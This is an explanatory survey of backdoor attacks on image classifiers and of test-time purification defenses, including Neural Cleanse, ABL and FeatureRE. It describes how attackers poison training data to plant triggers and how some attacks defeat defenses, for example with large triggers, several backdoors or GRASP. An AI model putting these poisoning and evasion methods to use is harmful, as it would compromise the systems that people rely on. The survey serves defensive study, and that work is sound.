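# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks: test-time purification

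## Backdoors in neural networks and how their removal is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or change the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Purification, or repair, means changing the trained model so that the trigger stops working but the normal behaviour remains. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit".

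The threat exists because many users do not train their own networks. Training can take weeks on many processors, so people send the job to a cloud service or download a trained network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), lists three openings for an attacker: a third-party dataset, a training platform, and a finished model. An attacker who supplies the finished model controls everything until the user runs it, including the training procedure, which an attacker who supplies only data cannot change.

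### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. In image networks, many neurons share the same small grid of weights, called a filter, which responds to a shape such as an edge wherever it occurs in the picture. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

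Training sets a network's weights using labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. The computer adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a batch of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained network, usually with less data and for a shorter time.

This procedure does not check whether labels are correct. If the training set labels every image with a white square as a 4, a network that learns to classify those images as 4s has a lower training loss than one that does not.

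### One attack from start to finish

*Neural Cleanse*, an early paper on defense by Wang, Yao and colleagues, illustrates a backdoor attack on a classifier for handwritten digits. The attacker picks a target class, 4, and a trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. The attacker then selects some training images at random, adds the white square to each, and changes their labels to 4, so a 7 with the square is labeled 4. Training then proceeds as usual on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

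The trained network classifies a plain 7 as a 7, because in most training images the strokes still predict the label. But it classifies any digit with the square as a 4, because in the poisoned images the strokes don't match the label and only the square predicts it.

Gu and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, using either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that they had checked was dark in every ordinary image. With the single pixel, they ran a separate attack for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The network without a backdoor had an accuracy of 99.5%. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, so an owner who tests such a network on ordinary images has no reason to reject it. On triggered images, the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's label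 at most 0.09% of the time.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

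In the last convolutional layer (the last layer of filters) of these traffic sign networks, some groups of neurons activated only when the trigger was in the picture, which suggests that a defender might find and remove them. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. When the researchers kept the filters of a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, was only 2.5 points less accurate on signs with the trigger.

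The attacker may need very little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make the network identify more than 90% of the faces with the trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, as the person the attacker had chosen.

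### Kinds of trigger

One formula covers many triggers. For each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the original image, p is the attacker's pattern and m is the trigger mask, a map of numbers between 0 and 1 that says how far the pattern replaces the image at each point. For the fixed patch of BadNets, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. The blended trigger of Chen and colleagues covers the whole picture: m has the same value at every pixel, so that a cartoon of Hello Kitty or a field of random noise shows faintly through. An attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, where a person might look, and a stronger one in the attack itself, since the success rate rises with the strength.

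Other attacks give a defender less to search for. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes the Input-Aware attack, in which a second network generates a new pattern for every image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoored network assigned 99.32% of the triggered images to the target class. When an image carried a pattern made for a different image, the network still gave the correct class 88.16% of the time.

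Their later attack, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), does not fit the formula because it bends the whole image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The distortion is smooth and stays the same from image to image. With plain training on warped images, networks learned small pixel artefacts of the warping, which a defender could detect. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained on correctly labelled images with other, random distortions, so that only the chosen warp activated the backdoor. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%, with clean accuracy at 94.15%.

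All of these are dirty-label attacks, meaning that they change the labels of the poisoned images. A person who looks through the training data may notice a bird labelled "cat". Clean-label attacks avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that stamping a patch on these images is not enough. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the classes. If the target class is "bird", the network can recognise the birds by their features without relying on the patch. They therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, so that a network would find them hard to classify but a person would still see a bird. The network then came to rely on the patch as a trigger.

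Clean-label attacks generally remain weaker, needing more poisoned images and reaching lower success rates, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They also make up only a small part of the evidence on backdoor removal. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tests seven attacks, and only one, which uses a faint pattern of sinusoidal stripes, leaves the labels correct. A method's average result across such a set is therefore little evidence of how well it removes clean-label backdoors.

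Attacks also differ in which class they assign to triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image is assigned to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class and is typically the next one in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. Gu and colleagues also tested an all-to-all attack on MNIST, and the network gave the attacker's label for all but 0.56% of triggered images. Some defenses look for one class that is unusually easy to reach, and they may miss an all-to-all backdoor because it need not produce such a class.

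### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, computed to make a network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor deliberately. Wang and colleagues add that one trigger works on images of many classes, while an adversarial change works only on the image it was computed for.

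The practical difference between backdoors and adversarial perturbations has exceptions on both sides. Universal adversarial perturbations are single changes that fool a network without a backdoor on many images, and the Input-Aware attack uses a separate trigger for each image. Origin is a safer way to tell the two apart, since a backdoor exists only if somebody tampered with the model or its training. A defender who searches for a small change that makes the network classify every image as a 4 may find a weakness that any network could have, and miss the attacker's trigger.

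### Three measures of a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. A repair should leave it nearly where it was.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as a conditional probability,

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the model, T adds the trigger, y is the true class and t is the target. The condition y ≠ t excludes images that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set of ten equal classes, just for recognising the 4s as 4s.

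The label correction rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, calls it robust accuracy, and *BDFirewall* (2025), which cleans the inputs without changing the model, calls it "poisoned sample accuracy". The model cannot assign an image to both the target class and its true class, so ASR and label correction rate add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of images on which the attack fails but the model is still wrong.

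That remainder can be large. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images divided equally among ten classes, so 9,000 lie outside the target class. The invented counts below compare a backdoored model with two repaired versions.

| | Before repair | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,400 | 9,300 | 9,300 |
| Triggered images assigned to the target class, of 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | 90 |
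| Triggered images assigned to their true class | 60 | 5,400 | 8,280 |
| Triggered images assigned to another wrong class | 30 | 3,510 | 630 |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| ASR | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Label correction rate | 0.7% | 60% | 92% |

The two repairs look equally excellent when measured by clean accuracy and ASR. Under repair A, however, the model still misclassifies 40% of images with the trigger, compared with only 7% of ordinary images. An attacker can no longer reliably make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but a sticker on the sign still has a good chance of making the car read something other than "stop". Repair B also prevents nearly all of these remaining errors caused by the trigger.

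A combined score can also hide the problem. BackdoorBench reports a "defense effectiveness rate", which takes the fall in ASR, subtracts any fall in clean accuracy, adds 1 and divides by 2. Repairs A and B both get (0.98 − 0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.985 out of 1. Wu and colleagues add a second score that rewards the gain in label correction and does distinguish A from B.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the remainder was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew through a traffic-sign dataset (43 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They attribute this to the number of classes, since more classes make the correct one harder to recover. That is plausible, but lower clean accuracy also explains part of the effect. A network of the same kind trained on clean data reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so it would mislabel a large share of triggered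 Tiny ImageNet images even without a backdoor. A label correction rate is therefore most informative alongside the same model's clean accuracy.

Many papers report only attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the common practice. Clean accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on single classes falls sharply.

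### What the defender has to work with

A defender can act during or after training, and purification takes place after. It usually assumes that the defender has the trained model and can read and change every weight. Li and colleagues note that access through an online interface that only returns predictions is not enough, because the user cannot modify a model that stays on someone else's server.

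The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples with correct labels. In BackdoorBench, methods that rely on fine-tuning get 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues describe a user who has the infected model and some validation data but lacks the original training set and so cannot retrain from scratch.

Removing a backdoor is hard because the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or which training examples the attacker poisoned. A defender who knew the trigger could stamp it on the clean set, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the model until the trigger no longer affected its answers. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) calls the loss for this procedure the "ideal purification loss". The paper's stated aim is to return every triggered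 image to its true class, and the label correction rate measures how often this happens.

Some experiments give the defender the trigger as a reference point. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) includes this case under the name "exact purification", alongside methods that don't use the trigger. One pruning method in BackdoorBench needs less than the usual setup provides, since it uses only the model's weights and no clean images.

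## Defending during training and defending after it

The defender described so far receives a finished model and never sees how it was made. Other defenders hold the training data, suspect that an attacker has poisoned some of it, and run the training themselves. Karim and colleagues distinguish training-time defenses, which train a clean model on poisoned data, from test-time defenses, which purify a model that already has a backdoor. An organisation often can't choose between them, because each has requirements that a user of the other may not meet.

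### Defenders who run the training

A training-time defender can inspect every example and change any part of the training procedure, but does not know which examples, if any, the attacker poisoned.

One option is to find and remove the poisoned examples. Common filters do this by training a network on the suspect data and comparing the activations of examples that share a label. A genuine 4 and a 7 with a white square both carry the label 4, but the network reaches that label from different features, so their activations tend to differ. One filter, Activation Clustering, splits the examples of each class into two groups and checks whether either group looks abnormal. Another, Spectral Signatures, flags examples that lie far out along the direction in which a class's activations vary most. The defender then discards the suspects and trains a new network on the rest. Li, Koren and colleagues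 (2021) tested both filters against six attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Both worked well on BadNets and one other attack but poorly on the remaining four. The researchers attributed the poor results to complex triggers that cover the whole image. A filter that misses a few hundred images may not stop an attack, because four of six attacks in the same paper came close to 100% success with only 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set.

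Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method that Li and colleagues propose, keeps all the data and changes the loss. It exploits the speed at which networks learn a trigger. When the researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The difference shrinks later, as the network learns the clean images too, so ABL holds it open artificially. For the first 20 of 100 epochs it minimises, for each example,

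sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and γ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples therefore stay near 0.5 while many poisoned ones drop through. ABL then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, and for the other 80 epochs it minimises

(average loss on the rest) − (average loss on the isolated examples)

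The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the labels of the isolated examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the isolated set has only 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the rest of the training data and continue to reinforce the backdoor. The method can still work because the poisoned images all have the same target label, so what the network unlearns on a few of them carries over to the others.

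Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.76% against 89.12%, a larger gap than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe it as nearly the same as that of a model trained on clean data. ASR remained higher for some attacks, at 16.23% for the blended trigger, 18.46% for the Input-Aware attack and 29.81% for the hardest attack in the set. The researchers suspect that a blended trigger resembles patterns that occur naturally in image backgrounds, which makes the poisoned images harder to isolate.

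ABL needs no clean set, but some other training-time defenses do. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) proposes a way to avoid this requirement. The defender makes a network unlearn the examples already identified as clean, then retrains it on the rest. This deliberately makes the network rely on the backdoor, so it separates poisoned examples from clean ones more clearly. The defender can then use that separation to train the real model.

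### Defenders who receive a finished model

Training-time defenses don't help a customer whose supplier did the training, because the supplier would have to run the defense and may be the attacker. In a second paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) raise this objection and also object to the heavy computation that training-time defenses require. They assume a defender who has a clean set 0.1% to 10% the size of the training data. A set that small is usually a poor basis for training a network from scratch, but it may be enough to correct one that already classifies well, as purification requires.

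The test-time defender also lacks poisoned examples, since a clean set contains none. ABL finds some in the training data and uses them to unlearn the backdoor. For defenders without such examples, Li and colleagues suggest combining ABL's unlearning step with Neural Cleanse, which synthesises a trigger from the model itself. Many purification methods synthesise a trigger and then fine-tune the model, while others try to avoid the synthesis.

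### One method, several names

A reader could easily take a "test-time defense" for one that inspects inputs, because "test time" and "inference time" both normally mean the period when a model is answering queries. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) avoid this confusion by naming four stages: pre-training, training-time, post-training and inference-time. In their scheme, changing the weights of a finished model is post-training defense, and "inference-time" covers only methods that work on incoming inputs.

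Other authors use these terms differently. The Fisher Information paper by Karim and colleagues lists mostly pruning methods, which remove neurons from the finished model, under "inference time defenses", while the group's other paper of the same year lists network pruning among the training-time defenses. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) use "mitigation" in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, and Wang and colleagues use "patching". "Purification" is also ambiguous, since Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) use it in *SemPurify* for cleaning images before they reach the model. Checking what a method needs and what it changes is safer than relying on its label.

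| Defense | What the defender needs | What changes | Names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The training data | The data, before the final training | Pre-training defense |
| Training-time defense | The training data and control of the training | The training procedure | Training-time defense, anti-backdoor learning |
| Purification | The weights and usually a clean set | The weights of the finished model | Test-time or post-training defense, repair, mitigation, patching |
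| Input filtering | The incoming inputs and, for many methods, only the model's predictions | The inputs, or which inputs get an answer | Inference-time defense, input purification |

### An input filter for comparison

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic input filter. The filter makes several copies of each incoming image, overlays a different picture on each copy, and runs them all through the model. An ordinary photograph of a stop sign becomes hard to recognise under other pictures, so the predictions vary from copy to copy. If the photograph carries a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class whichever picture is overlaid. The filter measures the variation as entropy, which is low when the predictions agree, and flags inputs with suspiciously low entropy.

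The backdoor stays in the model, so the filter has to catch every triggered input for as long as the model is in use. STRIP also leaves the user without a correct answer for the images it flags. Newer methods try to restore the image instead. SemPurify, for example, blurs each image to break up any trigger and then uses an image generator to restore the lost detail.

### Why repair a model that is already in use

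Wang and colleagues explain why it can be difficult for a user who discovers a backdoor to reject the model and get another. The user may have an uncommon task that no other supplier handles, or may depend on a particular "teacher" model, a large trained network that the user adapts to a new task and that only its owner can provide. Finding a new training service also takes resources and expertise. A user who cannot replace the model and does not have the original training data can only repair it.

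Third-party models are common enough for this to matter. In an industry survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023), 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune third-party models. Dunnett and colleagues cite this figure slightly less specifically, as the share who used third-party weights. Another 24.3% said they use no third-party models, and the rest gave some other answer or none. The researchers recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Each person answered for one project. The survey is decent evidence that the practice was widespread among people who built AI systems in 2023, but it doesn't measure the current rate among organisations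 or how many of those models had backdoors.

The same survey suggests that a supplied model can be an easier route for an attacker than a company's own data. Only 4.7% of participants said that outsiders could access both their training data and their model's inputs. An attacker needs both to plant a backdoor directly in the data and then use it, although they could also poison public data before the company collects it. The common practice of fine-tuning a supplied model does not always remove a backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived partial retraining on clean images.

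Computing time is another reason to repair the model. Retraining repeats the most computationally intensive step in making it. Input filtering avoids retraining but adds computation to every query. Yu and colleagues, who developed SemPurify, timed it and five other methods that clean inputs, using 50 images and one Nvidia A100 processor. The methods took from 0.005 to 15.3 seconds per image, and SemPurify took 0.51 seconds. At that speed, a service that receives a million images a day and cleans them one at a time would need about six such processors running continuously. Two of the methods were faster, but on the same dataset they left average ASRs of 20.29% and 35.66%, against 3.18% for SemPurify. A service could probably save time by processing images in batches, but it would have to keep filtering for as long as the model runs. A repair takes computing time once, and afterwards the model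 answers queries as fast as before, or nearly so if the method adds a component to it.

### Reasons not to

Purification needs the weights, so a customer who can only send queries to a model has to either persuade the provider to repair it or filter the inputs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy built their method for customers with query-only access. It covers one region of the image at a time, checks whether the prediction changes, and repaints the regions that seem responsible.

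Repair also changes the model, so its owner has to test it again before putting it back into service. Clean accuracy is easy to check on held-out images, and the owner should check it class by class. ASR is harder to check. Researchers can measure it because they planted the trigger, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can only test the repair against guesses at it. The owner can't rely on a method's published results either, because Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments on sixteen repair methods and found that performance varied considerably with the setting. Some repairs are also shallow. A filter may be worth using while the repaired model is being tested, since Wang and colleagues present filtering and patching as complementary.

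Repair lowers a model's accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. When Li and colleagues applied three repair methods to networks without one, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.4 to 7.7 points on traffic signs. An owner who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution will sometimes lose accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove.

Retraining is the better choice when the defender has trusted data and the means to train on them, because a network that has never learned from triggered images has no planted backdoor to remove. Even imperfectly filtered data can be worth retraining on. In Li and colleagues' experiment with BadNets on CIFAR-10, a defender who held the training data discarded the most suspicious 20% of it. A new network trained from scratch on the remainder had an ASR of 11.21% and a clean accuracy of 86.02%. When the defender instead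 kept the backdoored network and fine-tuned all its layers on the same remainder, the ASR was still 99.12%. Plain fine-tuning is a weak form of repair, so this comparison understates what purification can do, but it shows that a backdoor can remain almost fully effective after further training on mostly clean images.

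## Recovering the trigger from a trained model

A test-time defender who has only clean images can use trigger synthesis to make triggered ones. The defender searches for an input change that, like the attacker's trigger, makes the model assign images to one class, and can then apply that change to clean images. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) was the first method to do this, and most later methods keep part of its search.

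### Neural Cleanse

The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, adding the trigger is enough, whatever else the picture shows. The smallest change that moves all images into the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger. If the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, that change is also much smaller than the one needed for any other class.

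The defender doesn't know the target class, so Neural Cleanse tries each class in turn. For a candidate class t, it stamps one pattern p on every clean image x through one trigger mask m, in the same way as a patch or blended trigger (x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p), and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average loss on the stamped images x′, with t as the label) + λ · (sum of all values in m)

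The loss falls as the model assigns more stamped images to t. The added term penalises large masks, because without it the search could paste a speed limit sign over every picture. λ sets the balance between the two, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the stamped images to t. Gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that training uses, changes only m and p, not the model's weights.

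A model with ten classes yields ten masks. The size of a mask is the sum of its values, and Neural Cleanse checks whether any mask is abnormally small. It measures this with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median.

Suppose the ten masks have sizes 50, 52, 55, 48, 60, 53, 51, 57, 49 and 9. Their median is 51.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 8.5, 1.5, 0.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 42.5, and the median of those distances is 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gets about 4.45. The anomaly index of a class is its mask size's distance from the median divided by 4.45. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 42.5 / 4.45, or about 9.6. This is above the threshold of 2, so the method reports a backdoor with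 that class as its target. The class with the mask of size 60 has an index of 1.9, but the method ignores unusually large masks whatever their index.

If the test used the mean and standard deviation instead of relying on the median, the mask of size 9 would score only 2.9, because the mask itself lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the picture. One of these classified handwritten digits (10 classes), one classified German traffic signs (43 classes), and two recognised faces (65 and 1,283 people). The other two networks recognised 2,622 people and came from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack. In this attack, the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. One trigger was a square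 and the other a watermark, each covering 7% of the picture.

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. In four of the backdoored networks, the method flagged only the true target class. It also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in the network that recognises 1,283 people, and one extra class in one of the Trojan Attack networks. This is a good result, but the sample was small, and it favoured the method because all six triggers were fixed patterns that covered little of the picture.

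### How close the recovered triggers come

Each recovered trigger sent more than 97.5% of images to the target class, about the same as the attackers' triggers (more than 97.0%). However, the recovered triggers did not always look like the attackers' triggers. The table gives the sum of the mask values for each trigger.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
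| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the white square, with some pixels missing or off-colour. Wang and colleagues say these differences arise because a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the Trojan Attack networks, the recovered triggers were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the real ones, lay elsewhere in the picture and looked different.

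The activations show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. In the digit network, their average activation was 1.19 on clean images, 4.74 with the attacker's trigger and 4.20 with the recovered one. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, the averages were 2.14, 17.11 and 8.10, so the recovered trigger activated these neurons about half as strongly as the attacker's.

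How closely the recovered trigger matches the original affects what a defender can do with it. Wang and colleagues built an input filter that flags images whose activations resemble those caused by the recovered trigger. When they set it to wrongly flag 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on the BadNets networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack networks. Their main repair, retraining the network on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered trigger, depended less on a close match.

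### Where the assumptions break

The outlier test works only if the target class has a much smaller mask than the others, so a large trigger can defeat it. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic sign images, which are 32 pixels wide. Once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the mask for the target class was no longer unusually small. The limit was about 18% for digits and 39% for the network with 1,283 faces. It varies because the test compares the target's mask with those of the other classes, which are generally larger when there are more classes, since moving every image into a single class then takes a larger change.

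Neural Cleanse can succeed against blended triggers, although they should cause the same trouble because they cover the whole picture. At a strength of 10% on a 32 × 32 image, a blended trigger's mask values add up to 102, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 patch. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) retested Neural Cleanse in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, using ten CIFAR-10 networks per attack, each with a different target class, and five searches per network. For blended triggers, it identified the right target class in all 50 searches. The attacker's trigger is only an upper limit on the size of the change the search has to find, and a much smaller change may activate the same backdoor.

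Neural Cleanse did far worse on triggers that no single mask and pattern can describe. In the same test, it identified the right class in 16% of searches for WaNet and 18% for the Input-Aware attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. WaNet warps the image, so a pixel's new value depends on its neighbours in that image, and the Input-Aware attack has no single pattern to recover. In these cases, the search may return an unrelated weakness instead.

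Several backdoors in one model can defeat the outlier test even when the search works. If four more masks in the worked example had size 9 instead of 48, 49, 50 and 51, the median would fall to 30.5 and the smallest masks would score only 0.7. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The limit was 3 of 10 classes for digits and 375 of 1,283 for faces. The search still recovered the right trigger for every affected class, so a cautious defender could skip the outlier test and retrain against all the recovered triggers. Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign network with a backdoor for every class, and the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

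An attacker can also plant several triggers for one class. When nine white squares in different places all triggered the same class, one run of Neural Cleanse found and patched only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

The search also assumes that the trigger works on images from every other class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as an assumption of trigger reconstruction in general. An attacker could train a trigger that makes the model misclassify only stop signs as speed limit signs. The defender would have to search each pair of source and target classes separately to find it, which means 1,806 searches for 43 classes of traffic sign. Wang and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a single affected pair, and it worked.

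### The cost of one search per class

Even without searching pairs, the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. For the network that recognizes 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on an Nvidia Titan X processor, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues say the full search can take up to 17 days for larger models such as the Trojan Attack networks.

Stopping most of the searches early reduced the running time. After about ten steps, the set of classes with the smallest masks had mostly stopped changing, so the method could finish the search for only the 100 best candidates and 100 random classes, which served as the comparison group. For the 1,283 people, this took 1.3 hours and still found the target class, with nine false flags instead of 23.

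Early stopping is risky if the true target starts slowly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe one such network in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The target class had a larger mask than many non-target classes until the fifth round of the search. A method called K-Arm found it because it chooses which class to work on next partly by how fast the class's mask is shrinking. The choice is also partly random, so a class that starts badly can still get another turn. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another method that searches every class.

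Other early successors tried to recover better triggers, as well as to recover them faster. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one that recovers candidate triggers for several classes at once and another, TABOR, that adds further penalties to the loss to make the recovered trigger more faithful to the original.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A small mask can also come from a strong natural feature, such as the grass in pictures of cows, because adding grass to other images can make the model classify them as cows. Reese and colleagues report that these natural triggers caused many false alarms in the TrojAI competitions.

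Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds a small set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the predictions. It then finds the neurons that account for the effect of the recovered trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger has mostly reproduced an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. The check requires clean images from both classes.

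An attacker can also interfere with the search for the trigger. Researchers in the same programme developed GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient descent no longer finds it, though the trigger still works. Despite these problems, Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" to detection in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger.

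### Recovering a range of triggers

The Trojan Attack results suggest that many different triggers can activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains that the attacker's trigger moves an image's features (its activations in an internal layer) into a region that the remaining layers assign to the target class. Any other input change that moves the features into that region is an alternative trigger, even if it looks nothing like the attacker's. A search that returns one pattern finds only one of these triggers, and retraining against that pattern may leave others effective.

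Distribution-based methods therefore try to recover a whole range of triggers. Dunnett and colleagues describe the general task as generating a triggered dataset from clean data and the model's weights, and note that these methods try to model the distribution of the attacker's triggers. An early example is *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, by Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. The defender trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into patterns. Its loss is low when the patterns make the model assign clean images to the candidate class and when they differ from one another. Without the second condition, the generator could produce the same strong pattern every time. The defender can then draw many triggers from the generator and retrain the model against all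 of them.

This helps when the search assumes the right form of trigger but finds only one of many solutions. It does not help when the trigger is a warp, which no added pattern can reproduce.

### Searching in the network's features

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022; not the Neural Cleanse group) used the network's internal features to search for the trigger. Their method, FeatureRE, is based on the observation that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture. Some features should therefore have nearly the same values in all images with the trigger, while the others vary with the content. When the researchers plotted the features of networks with six kinds of backdoor, most of the triggered images lay close to a hyperplane (a flat surface), and the clean images did not. This held even for WaNet and the Input-Aware attack, whose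 triggers have no fixed pixel pattern.

FeatureRE splits the network after its last convolutional layer. Call the part before the split A and the part after it B, so that A(x) holds the features of image x. The method searches for two things at once. One is a feature mask u, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which marks the features that belong to the backdoor. The other is a trigger function F, a small network that takes an image and returns a changed one, and can therefore warp it or treat each image differently. For a candidate class t, the method minimises

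loss of B( (1 − u) · A(x) + u · q ), with t as the label

where q is the average of u · A(F(x)) over the clean images. In words, the method takes the features of an ordinary image, overwrites the marked ones with the values that they typically have after F has changed an image, and checks whether the rest of the network now predicts t.

Features have no natural limits like the range of colours in a pixel, so the search needs some constraints:

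- F(x) must stay close to x, because attackers usually want triggered images to look normal.
- The marked features must have nearly the same values in all the changed images, so that they lie near a hyperplane.
- The mask u must stay small, with a default limit of 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor with target t if overwriting the features in this way sends more than 80% of images to t. It still has to try each class as the possible target.

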